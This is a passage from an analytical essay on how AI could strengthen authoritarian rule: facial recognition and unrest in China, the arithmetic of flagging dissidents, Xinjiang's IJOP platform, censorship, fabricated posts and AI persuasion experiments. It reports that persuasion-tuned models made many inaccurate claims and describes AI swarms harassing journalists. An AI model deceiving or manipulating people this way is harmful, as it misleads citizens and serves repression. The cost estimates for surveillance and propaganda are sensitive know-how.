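MIRI's draft treaty would interfere even less with this surveillance. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with eight billion parameters would need about 11 H100 chips at full speed, or perhaps 30 in practice. The treaty would require that many chips to be kept in a monitored facility, but it would allow them to be used to read citizens' messages.

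The calculation leaves out interception, storage, voice calls and pictures, and it assumes that the agency can read the messages. End-to-end encryption hides the text from everyone except the sender and recipient, including the company that carries it. To read it, a government has to hack phones, force companies to weaken their apps, or ban the apps and push people towards ones it can monitor. For a state that has done none of these, encryption is a much bigger obstacle than the price of a model.

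### Does facial recognition prevent unrest?

Cheap surveillance may not keep a government in power. Beraja and colleagues tested whether it does by combining three sets of records from China. From news reports, they collected 9,267 incidents of political unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats. From a finance ministry database, they collected almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, of which 28,023 were public-security contracts with facial-recognition firms. They also used a register of the firms' software.

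The study first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy more facial recognition. It compared unrest in each prefecture (the level of government below a province) in one quarter with police purchases there in the next, controlling for lasting differences between prefectures and for national trends. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. Based on the paper's summary figures, that is roughly 0.7 extra contracts after 18 extra incidents.

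This could be misleading if something else, such as rapid growth, caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects unrest but should not otherwise affect police purchases, as an instrument. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can influence whether a city has one too. A statistical procedure chose the most useful predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Using only the unrest that these predicted, the researchers found a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. But the procedure splits the data at random, and these figures come from a single split. The median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24, so the true effect is probably closer to the estimate from the simple comparison.

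The next question was whether the purchases worked. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a direct comparison would make AI look as if it caused unrest. The researchers instead asked whether unrest-prone weather had less effect in places where the police already held more AI. In simplified form, their model was

unrest = β₁ × (AI already held) + β₂ × (unrest-prone weather) + β₃ × (weather × AI already held).

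They estimated β₂ at 0.92 and β₃ at −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction was larger where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, but cameras without facial recognition had no detectable effect.

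Better governance in the prefectures that buy AI could also explain the result. As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the analysis with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks. Those purchases had no statistically significant effect on unrest, which suggests that police use was responsible. But the main estimate for police AI is significant only at the 10% level, although it is stronger with some controls. The gap between the police and placebo estimates is only about one and a half standard errors if the two are treated as independent.

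Police contracts also helped the firms that won them. Within two years of a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. About half were for commercial customers. To see whether any government contract would have had this effect, Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with those from other public bodies in similarly restless places. Police contracts led to almost ten more products than the other contracts did, but only about four more after accounting for the size of the firm and the contract. A ban on general AI would not stop the possible cycle they describe, in which unrest creates demand for surveillance, the demand improves the technology, and the technology strengthens the regime.

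The researchers do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, only that it contributes to the state's power to coerce. Their data end before police began using language models. The study also counts reported unrest, so if better surveillance helped officials suppress news of protests, AI would seem to prevent incidents that it had only helped to hide. The researchers reply that China has generally not censored news of local unrest, and that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

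A later study, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented in August 2026, supports the finding about cameras. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images from China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, but camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total. In the most heavily watched places, cameras reduced protests within 200 metres, though some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. The city-level result is an association, and other differences between cities could explain it. Still, both studies suggest that the ability to identify people matters more than the ability to film them.

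Surveillance can also provoke the dissent it is meant to prevent. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong uses a formal model to show that surveillance may create a climate of fear, but may also give citizens an occasion to coordinate if they have access to public information. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* accepts that surveillance can make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run, and mainly criticizes the claim that governments can predict dissent.

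### Repression in place of welfare

Surveillance that prevents protests may also change how a government treats the rest of the population. Xu argues that dictators provide public goods partly because they cannot tell committed opponents from people with milder grievances. Committed opponents are expensive to win over, but they need the others to join them, and better services can dissuade the others from joining. A government that can identify its committed opponents can arrest them instead, so it has less reason to pay for services. Xu's argument adds the leader's lack of information to selectorate theory, which explains public goods by the number of supporters a leader needs.

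Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, which reached different parts of China at different times. About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, while about 280 had not. Counties in the early group later spent 11.6% more on public security than the others, relative to earlier trends. Another method, which accounts for past spending, gives 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. The early prefectures were those that had won awards from the police ministry for completing the work, so their police may already have been unusually ambitious. Xu found no difference in trend before 2005, but this does not fully rule out that explanation.

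The second phase added street cameras, which about 660 pilot counties and districts had received by 2012. Each of these places recorded about 0.1 more political arrests a year than others did. The average was 0.13, so Xu concludes that arrests almost doubled.

After the first phase, the average county with a completed system spent about 29 million yuan more a year on security than it otherwise would have, and about 31 million less on welfare. Welfare budgets still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. The evidence from the second phase is weaker. Counties with the cameras had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, but Xu found no clear effect on the number of welfare centres or school pupils. The largest falls were in harvests of crops such as cotton, which Xu uses as a sign of public spending on agriculture, though many other things affect a harvest.

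The effect on arrests lasted at least four years. By 2017, police in counties with and without the cameras were again arresting similar numbers of activists. Xu suggests that the police may have already imprisoned most of the dissidents they could find, or that the rest had learned to avoid surveillance, but the data do not show which explanation is correct.

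## Predicting who will oppose the government

Xu's findings concern people the police already regarded as troublemakers. A government would gain more by identifying opponents before they act, and companies have offered software to do this for years. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, quotes a 2009 pamphlet in which IBM promised Chinese officials that they could "prevent problems before they happen".

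Predicting who will oppose the government is harder than identifying people. An officer can check a camera's face match against an identity card, but cannot check a prediction that a woman will organise a protest next year in the same way, because she may not have decided yet.

### From a score to an arrest

In the simplest risk scores, officials choose how many points each trait is worth. In Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live, administrators rated people as high, medium or low risk. According to Kang, they often used a 100-point score and deducted points for growing a beard, being aged between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. A statistical system bases the value of each trait on past cases. Developers supply records of known organisers and other people, and the software calculates how much more common each trait is among the organisers.

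Suppose one person in 10,000 is an organiser, and organisers are ten times as likely as others to have visited the capital last month and twenty times as likely to have phoned a known activist. If the two traits occur independently, someone with both has 200 times the average odds of being an organiser, or 200 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 2%.

An arrest is all or nothing, so someone has to choose the score at which the police act. Let L be the cost to the regime of missing an organiser, and C the cost of detaining a harmless person. Detaining someone who has probability p of being an organiser pays when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

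p > C / (C + L).

If the government considers missing an organiser 99 times as bad as a wrongful detention, the threshold is 1% and the police detain the woman. If it considers it only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10% and they leave her alone. More data can improve the estimate of p, but how much worse one error is than the other is a political judgement. In the surveillance systems that China exports, human analysts review the alerts and adjust the sensitivity, according to a study of leaked documents described in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026).

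### Why most flagged people are harmless

Three numbers determine how many flags are correct. The base rate, b, is the share of the population who really are organisers. The detection rate, d, is the share of organisers whom the system flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless people whom it flags. In a population of N people, the system correctly flags Nbd organisers and wrongly flags N(1 − b)f others. N cancels out, so the share of flagged people who are organisers is

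bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

In a country of 100 million people with 10,000 organisers, the share of organisers, b, is 0.0001. A system that detects 90% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 9,000 organisers and 999,900 harmless people. Fewer than 1% of those flagged are organisers. Detecting every organiser would barely help, since it would add only 1,000 names to a list of about a million. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.01% of everyone else, it would flag 9,999 harmless people, and organisers would make up 47% of the list.

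The police cannot get that result just by raising the threshold, because they would also miss more organisers. We can estimate how many more by assuming that the scores of organisers and of harmless people follow two bell curves of equal width.

| System | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged | Organisers' share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, low threshold | 9,900 | 100 | 10 million | 0.1% |
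| Original, medium threshold | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.9% |
| Original, high threshold | 4,600 | 5,400 | 10,000 | 31% |
| Better system | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 47% |

In the original system, the centres of the two curves are 3.6 standard deviations apart. The better system needs a gap of 5.0.

A list on which 99% of the names are wrong can still be useful to the police. The million people flagged at the medium threshold include nine-tenths of the organisers, so the police can ignore the other 99 million people. If each check takes an officer one day, about 4,500 officers could work through the list in a year. If the officers had the same error rates as the software but made independent mistakes, their checks would leave 8,100 organisers and about 10,000 harmless people on the list. But officers who look at the same phone records as the software will often repeat its mistakes. A language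 model could read each person's messages as a further check. The single-task ban would forbid this, but the other two bans would usually allow it.

### What superhuman accuracy would require

Software can identify opponents better than any secret policeman and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose experienced officers wrongly suspect 5% of harmless people. Software that detected as many organisers but wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless people would be superhuman, yet it would still produce the list of a million people. Half its flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged about one harmless person in 11,000.

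The data probably cannot support that. The country in the example has only 10,000 organisers to learn from, and the police know only the ones they have caught, who may have been the careless ones. Detention also hides mistakes, because once the police have locked someone up, they cannot find out whether that person would have organised anything. Developers of face recognition have neither problem, since they can test their software on millions of photographs of people whose names they know.

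Some future opponents also have no history of opposition for a system to detect. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province who began filing complaints after local officials ordered them off their land in 2009. Records of the family's travel and phone calls from before that order could hardly have shown that they would spend the next 16 years petitioning. A system might have done better at identifying future petitioners by predicting which officials were about to seize land.

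### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the threshold is low, a regime punishes many harmless people and provokes a backlash, but if it is high, real opponents remain free to organise. They argue that better engineering cannot remove the dilemma, partly because real threats are rare, as in the example above. Citizens also learn to avoid detection, for instance by covering their faces, speaking in code or switching to private messages. Officials manipulate the figures too, because Beijing judges local officials by whether they maintain stability, which gives them strong reasons to stop protests and petitions before these count against them.

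Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the result to be "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control around sensitive moments, then loosens it abruptly and repairs the damage with propaganda. Their main example is the end of China's zero-covid policy. Local officials had enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years when protests broke out across the country in November 2022. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. On 7 December, Beijing announced its broadest relaxation of the rules.

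The example fits the theory only in part. The covid controls were meant to find people who might be infected, so their false positives were healthy people in lockdown rather than loyal citizens misidentified as dissidents. The government was also under economic and administrative strain, which might have forced it to retreat even without protests. Still, the episode shows that controls on the whole population can anger people who had no previous quarrel with the state. It also shows that the government had little need for prediction once the protests had happened. Police traced participants afterwards, and Human Rights Watch (2023) cites reports that officers searched people's phones by hand to find them.

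If citizens overestimate the accuracy of surveillance, they may censor themselves even when nobody is watching. In *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, a University of Georgia summary of the research, Anastasopoulos calls this perception a bluff and argues that democracy activists can weaken it by explaining how often such systems fail. That advice would help most where the penalty for a false flag is mild, because people who might spend a year in a camp over a software error have little reason to be reassured that errors are common.

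### How fear spoils the data

Repression also damages the data that a prediction system learns from. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so the more a state represses, the less its data reveal about dissent. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

Yang tested the idea on censorship, where a model has to recognise politically sensitive posts. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes the experiment, which used ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and a sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. The model became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when the government would need it most. Training it on more censored posts hardly helped, because those posts left out the same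 opinions.

Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved the model considerably. An authoritarian government can therefore learn about dissent from what people abroad write freely, but only imperfectly, because they write differently from people who live under censorship. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, thinks foreign data do not make up for the loss. He suggests that Chinese citizens on Western platforms should write plainly, so that the censors cannot collect examples of the coded language used at home.

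Censorship can distort a model in less obvious ways too. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two sets associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. A police system built on the Baidu Baike embeddings would have the government's view of these subjects built in.

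Neither study tested predictions about individuals, and the problem may be smaller for other kinds of data. People can stop posting about politics more easily than they can stop travelling or using electricity. But a government can learn little about someone's politics from their electricity use, so such records are weak evidence even if they are harder to manipulate.

### When a regime can afford to be wrong

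All of this matters less to a ruler who does not mind imprisoning harmless people. A low C in the threshold formula means that the police should act on very weak suspicion. Similarly, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, conclude from a formal model that a rational dictator with poor information about enemies will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies. They compared the model with records of Stalin's three major waves of repression.

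An imprecise list can also deter people from organising. In the example with a million false positives, a harmless person has a 1% chance of detention and an organiser has a 90% chance. Anyone thinking of becoming an organiser therefore has a strong reason not to, even though more than 99% of the detainees are harmless. The deterrent depends on the 89-percentage-point gap between those chances, and hardly at all on the share of flags that are correct. It weakens if the police start arresting people at random, because staying out of politics then gives less protection.

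Cost also limits how widely a state can act on its predictions. Kang reports that police recorded spending about $37,000 to stop the Yangs from petitioning. A false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 14 million of China's 1.4 billion people. Watching them would cost about $52 billion even at a tenth of that amount per person. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent roughly four times as much on domestic security in 2019. A state can afford crude prediction more easily if it confines the harshest treatment to one region or group.

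### The Xinjiang platform

China did this in Xinjiang with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that combines data about the region's residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* is based on a copy of the app officials used with IJOP. The organisation hired a security company to reverse engineer the app, but could not examine the central system.

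The data came from cameras, checkpoints, phones, electricity meters and officials who visited people's homes. Much of the platform appeared to be simple rules. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the app prompted an officer to investigate. Other triggers included using too much electricity, having a relative with a new phone number, and using any of 51 internet tools such as WhatsApp. None of the three bans on general AI would stop a government from using rules like these.

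The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), a leaked police document dated 25 June 2017, shows what happened to people flagged during one week in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Not detainable for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
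| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |
| Total flagged | 24,412 | 100% |

"Education and training" meant internment. A manual from the same leak set a minimum stay of one year, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), although some former detainees said they got out sooner.

Officers who followed up the flags found people who had moved away, phones registered in other people's names, and dead people whose documents were still in use. The command called these cases "risks within risks" and ordered officials to pursue them harder, though most police forces would count such findings against the software. Four days later, the command reported in its *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2019) that it had screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users of a file-sharing app and singled out 40,557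 of them. It listed 32 people as having joined terrorist organisations. Officials were to send anyone they could not clear of suspicion to "concentrated training". This reversed the burden of proof, so missing or muddled data became a reason to detain someone.

Police phone searches in Urumqi, the regional capital, show that accurate software can still produce useless predictions. Human Rights Watch analysed nine months of results from an app that compared the files on people's phones with a police list of about 50,000 "violent and terrorist" files. The app matched files by their digital signatures, a method that rarely causes errors. It made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones and found listed files on about 1,400. Only 4% of those phones, or about 56, held files that Human Rights Watch could identify as calling for violence. Another 12% held common religious material, such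 as readings of the Quran. Nearly half held files that the researchers could not identify, so the number with calls for violence may be higher. Even so, the main fault was in the list, and a better matching program would have flagged more religious material.

Human Rights Watch (2020) also obtained a list of more than 2,000 people in Aksu prefecture whom officials had detained after the platform apparently flagged them. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10% of them, but accused none of that group of committing or plotting violence. About four in five of that group were on the list because of a relative's conduct. One woman was detained for receiving four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Nobody can calculate the platform's false-positive rate from leaked lists of detainees, because the lists omit the harmless people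 it correctly ignored.

Officials distorted the results in both directions. One told Human Rights Watch that they had first arrested people for offences such as sharing terrorist videos, but later had quotas to fill and picked up drunkards, lazy people and neighbours who argued. VoxEU's *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns* describes a similar incentive in Stalin's Soviet Union, where the regime judged its secret police by whether they fulfilled planned "limits". As the Xinjiang official and his colleagues grew tired, they began to fake their checks by asking a villager whether he had been working in his fields and entering the expected answer in the app. This is one person's account, but it supports Anastasopoulos and Lian's point about gaming and suggests that officials, as well as citizens, were corrupting the data.

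Few officials could safely object to the platform's targets. A former engineer for the Xinjiang government told Kang that officers had instructions to treat them as "absolutely correct" because "computers cannot lie". Engineers at one supplier had to fix a software bug before hundreds of people it had wrongly rated as high-risk could be released. The former engineer said the authorities would rather seize thousands of innocent people than let one criminal escape.

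Xinjiang therefore supports the argument that a regime can use predictions even if they are inaccurate. The government detained up to a million people and kept control of the region, but much of that control depended on officers and officials. Kang reports that the authorities recruited nearly 100,000 officers and connected more than 7,000 police outposts. Human Rights Watch reports that they sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents. A million detainees is about 8% of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Detaining the same share of China's whole population would mean detaining more than 100 million people, including many whose work and loyalty the government needs.

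### Different thresholds for different people

A regime can partly escape the calibration dilemma by treating people differently according to how much it needs them. The command did so in its bulletin of 25 June. A flagged public official who turned out to have no problem under the rules could clear up the matter with his employer and sign a guarantee. Students were to receive "criticism and education". An unemployed farmer had no such route. The zero-covid controls, by contrast, applied to the whole population, including the majority whose cooperation the government relied on.

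Prediction may work better against a ruler's own colleagues, who cause most dictators' falls, according to Svolik's figures. If ten of a country's 1,000 senior officers were plotting a coup, a system with 90% detection and a 1% false-positive rate would flag nine plotters and about ten loyal officers, so nearly half its flags would be correct. With the same error rates, less than 1% of flags would be correct in the general population, because plotters are a hundred times as common among these officers as organisers are among citizens.

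The officers would be harder to predict, however. A country has few past coups to learn from, and senior officers know what the security services monitor. Mistakes would also be more dangerous for the ruler, since purging ten loyal generals gives the remaining ones a reason to act before they are purged too. Even the people who operate the system may fear it. In Xinjiang, a young police officer who had sent many people to the camps was himself flagged, and his colleagues came to take him away.

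## Propaganda and censorship

A government that cannot predict who will oppose it can still try to control what everyone reads. It can delete messages, choose which of the remaining ones people see, or try to persuade people directly. Narrow systems can do the first two, but persuasion is harder for them because a program that can answer whatever a voter says is already close to a general-purpose model.

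### Deleting posts

Censorship software selects posts to remove. Its operators want to catch forbidden posts quickly and leave the rest alone, but first they have to decide what to forbid. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) worked out what China's censors were looking for. In the first half of 2011, the researchers downloaded posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could reach them, then checked back and found that about 13% had disappeared. In three cases they followed closely, most deletions came within 24 hours.

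They also identified the events behind 87 sudden bursts of discussion and compared the share of posts deleted during each burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. The share rose by 27 percentage points on average when the event was a protest or might lead to one, and fell slightly when it was a government policy or other news. Harsh criticism of the leaders did not make a post more likely to be deleted. Censors also deleted posts supporting an environmental campaigner whom the central government backed, probably because he had a record of organising people. The study could not count posts that filters blocked before publication or that people were too afraid to write.

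This rule is easier to apply than it sounds, because a censor only has to judge whether a post is about a particular event, not whether it will cause a protest. Even so, people did most of the censoring in 2011. Keyword filters were easy to fool with puns, such as writing "river crab" for the similar-sounding official slogan "harmonious society". Individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors, and the state had another 20,000 to 50,000 internet police.

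A narrow text classifier could now replace many of those readers, although Yang's experiment suggests that it would be least accurate in a crisis. Someone would also have to label posts about each new event by hand before the classifier could find the rest, whereas a general-purpose model could start from a one-sentence description. The single-task ban would slow the censors at the beginning of a crisis, when delay harms them most, but they would still need far fewer people than in 2011.

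### Fabricated posts and ranked feeds

Chinese officials also add posts of their own. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analyzes 43,757 posts that government commentators wrote while posing as ordinary citizens. The posts come from the leaked emails of the propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. Most of them praised China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other patriotic symbols. The commentators almost never argued with the government's critics, contrary to what journalists and academics had generally believed. They coordinated the timing of their posts, which suggests that they were trying to change the subject when a discussion might lead to protest. King and colleagues estimate that the government fabricates 448 million posts a year, but this figure is less certain than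 their finding about content because they extrapolated it from a district of fewer than 500,000 people.

A language model could write all 448 million of these posts for about $18,000 a year. This assumes the prices used earlier for reading private messages, 50 word fragments per post, and 200 fragments of instructions for the model to read before writing each one. Without a language model, a government could still recycle a stock of slogans, since cheerleading does not require replying to anyone. Either way, it would no longer need most of its commentators, who number 250,000 to 300,000 by academic estimates and any of whom could expose the scheme.

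Feed-ranking software chooses among posts that already exist. It takes in what each user has watched, liked and skipped, predicts how likely they are to respond to each available post, and shows the likeliest first. The owner can add a political goal:

score = predicted engagement + λ × political value,

where λ is the weight the owner gives to politics. Suppose a user has an 8% chance of clicking on a video about a failing bank and a 5% chance of clicking on one about a new railway. If officials give the railway video a political value of 1 and the bank video 0, any λ above 0.03 puts the railway first. Chinese websites often left a notice where a post had been, sometimes with cartoon policemen, but the maker of a demoted video has nothing to show anyone. Ranking software is narrow, and none of the three bans on general AI would forbid it. It also needs few accomplices, because a handful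 of engineers can change λ for a whole country.

### Rulers who try to look competent

These tools suit the kind of ruler described in *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019). Unlike the terror-based dictators of the twentieth century, an informational autocrat stays in power mainly by convincing the public that he is competent. He holds elections, keeps violence limited and hidden, and manipulates the news. The paper's examples include Vladimir Putin's Russia, Alberto Fujimori's Peru and Viktor Orbán's Hungary.

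Guriev and Treisman argue that authoritarian leaders have replaced violence with propaganda. Their data cover leaders who lasted at least five years. Among those who took power in the 1980s, 62% were responsible for more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for the 1970s group to 16% for the 2000s group. These figures show a clear decline in violence but do not prove that propaganda took its place. Guriev and Treisman also mention rising education and international pressure as likely causes.

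*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) presents a formal model in which citizens cannot observe the ruler's competence directly. They infer it from their living standards, state propaganda and what a well-informed elite says in independent media, and overthrow him if they conclude he is incompetent.

A simplified example shows how citizens can judge propaganda. Suppose a citizen thinks the ruler is as likely to be competent as not. Competent rulers always get good coverage on the evening news, and incompetent ones fake it one time in five. After a favourable broadcast, the citizen should put the chance of competence at 1 / (1 + 0.2), or 83%. If AI made faking so easy that every incompetent ruler could do it, the broadcast would carry no information and the chance should stay at 50%. A citizen who didn't know faking had become easy would still put it at 83%. Living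 standards are harder to fake. If a steep rise in food prices is three times as likely under an incompetent ruler, a citizen who sees one should lower the chance from 50% to 25%.

A ruler also has to keep the informed elite quiet, which can be expensive. Fujimori's intelligence chief paid television stations million-dollar bribes to skew their coverage. Where most people get their news from one or two apps, a ruler has fewer owners to bribe, but each has more leverage.

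China fits this account only partly. Guriev and Treisman's *Spin Dictators* describes Xi Jinping as a master of high-tech repression, and his government combines censorship with the arrests and surveillance described earlier. Informational autocrats can also turn to force when persuasion fails. After a 2016 coup attempt, Turkey's government detained tens of thousands of people.

### How persuasive is conversation with AI?

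Researchers have measured direct persuasion more carefully than the other mechanisms. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking for about nine minutes to a model instructed to move them towards a set position. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards that position than a control group that had no such conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, participants still showed 36% to 42% of its original effect.

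The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, or what looked like evidence. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by 15.9 points, but about 30% of their factual claims were inaccurate.

A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000. Across the four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human.

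| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

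In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fading may not matter for a campaign that reaches people just before a vote, but a ruler who wants lasting loyalty would have to keep repeating the conversations.

Changing what people think is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults were asked to sign real petitions. In the second, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A government could therefore use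 AI more easily to bring its supporters to a rally than to convert its opponents. Its opponents could also use AI to gather sympathisers, which China's censors try to prevent. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk in Britain, so the result may not extend to protests where the police make arrests.

### Can a small model do it?

A limit on training might not remove most of this danger, because models below the limit may be nearly as persuasive as larger ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points. GPT-4o used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 38 times the maximum in MIRI's draft treaty. On that trend, a model trained at the treaty's limit would be only about 2.5 points less persuasive than GPT-4o. Other evidence on size is mixed. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*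 (2025) reports that larger models were more persuasive, but the listeners in its simulations were also AI models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant differences between three families of models, though it had few studies of each.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to specialize a small model in persuasion. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a freely available model with eight billion parameters, whose training took less computation than the treaty's limit. Training this model and a much larger one on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain. In a second method, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model chose the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly equal to that of GPT-4o as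 of August 2024.

The judge, however, was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations. The small model therefore matched the large one only with the large one's help, and the experiment did not test whether a small judge would do as well. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reviews other work in which a small model became more persuasive than models like GPT-4 after learning from another model's explanations of why some tweets persuade better than others. This suggests that a propaganda ministry might need a strong model only while training its own. It could use any strong model already in circulation when a ban took effect.

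The single-task ban would forbid even the small model, but it would not end written propaganda. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a fixed 200-word message moved participants' views by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with the same model. AI wrote those messages, but a ministry needs only a few good ones on each issue, and people can write them. Narrow software could then choose which message each person sees. The ban would remove perhaps a third of the immediate effect on each person reached.

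### Swarms of AI accounts

Few people will seek out a government chatbot to discuss politics, but a swarm of AI agents would go to them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, work across platforms and need little human oversight. A swarm could study who follows whom, join a town's online forum, and spend months making it seem that most residents distrust the opposition. Because people often judge an opinion by how many others appear to hold it, the swarm could influence residents without winning any arguments.

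The accounts could also harass a journalist until she stopped writing. Harassment may suit a ruler better than persuasion, because it works even if nobody believes the posts.

Older botnets post similar messages on similar schedules, which helps platforms find them. A swarm needs general-purpose models to hold varied conversations on any subject, so the single-task ban would push propagandists back towards the older methods. Under the other two bans, they could still build swarms from permitted models.

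Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that most of the harms they describe are predictions. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, likewise describes the full capabilities of swarms as still emerging. The best evidence of the obstacles swarms would face comes from a campaign run by people, in which Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts to try to influence American politics in 2016. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could overcome the cost and slow pace of such operations. AI could certainly produce more posts, but more people would not necessarily read them.

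### Why experiments overstate the effect

Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid for their attention. Suppose a government's chatbot gets 5% of adults to talk to it for 14 minutes, the typical length in the 2026 debating experiments. If each person's opinion moves 12.9 points, average opinion among all adults moves by about 0.6 points, and by about 0.1 once the individual effect has faded to 1.9 points. Getting people to talk to the chatbot matters more than making it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so control of the software that ranks what people see is more valuable than a slightly better chatbot.

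Rivals can also use the same models. If both sides in an election do, their efforts may partly cancel out. The companies that supply the models would then have an advantage, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. This could give them political power even when every party has equal access.

Distrust may protect people less than one would hope. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Hungary's April 2026 election offers some evidence on a separate question, whether distrust of a known propagandist protects people.

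### Does control of the media remove these limits?

Orbán had governed Hungary for 16 years, a period "marked by media control and restrictions on press freedoms", according to the Associated Press article *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán's defeat* (2026). *Waarom Orbáns propagandamachine niet langer werkte*, by Demeny and Kreko, describes how his party, Fidesz, had concentrated the media in the hands of friendly owners. Fidesz still lost heavily, with 36.7% of the vote, down from 54.1% in 2022, against 55.3% for Péter Magyar's TISZA party, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a campaign group's analysis. The group also judged that Orbán's use of AI in the campaign had failed to persuade, but it offers lessons to opponents of authoritarian governments and is not a neutral observer.

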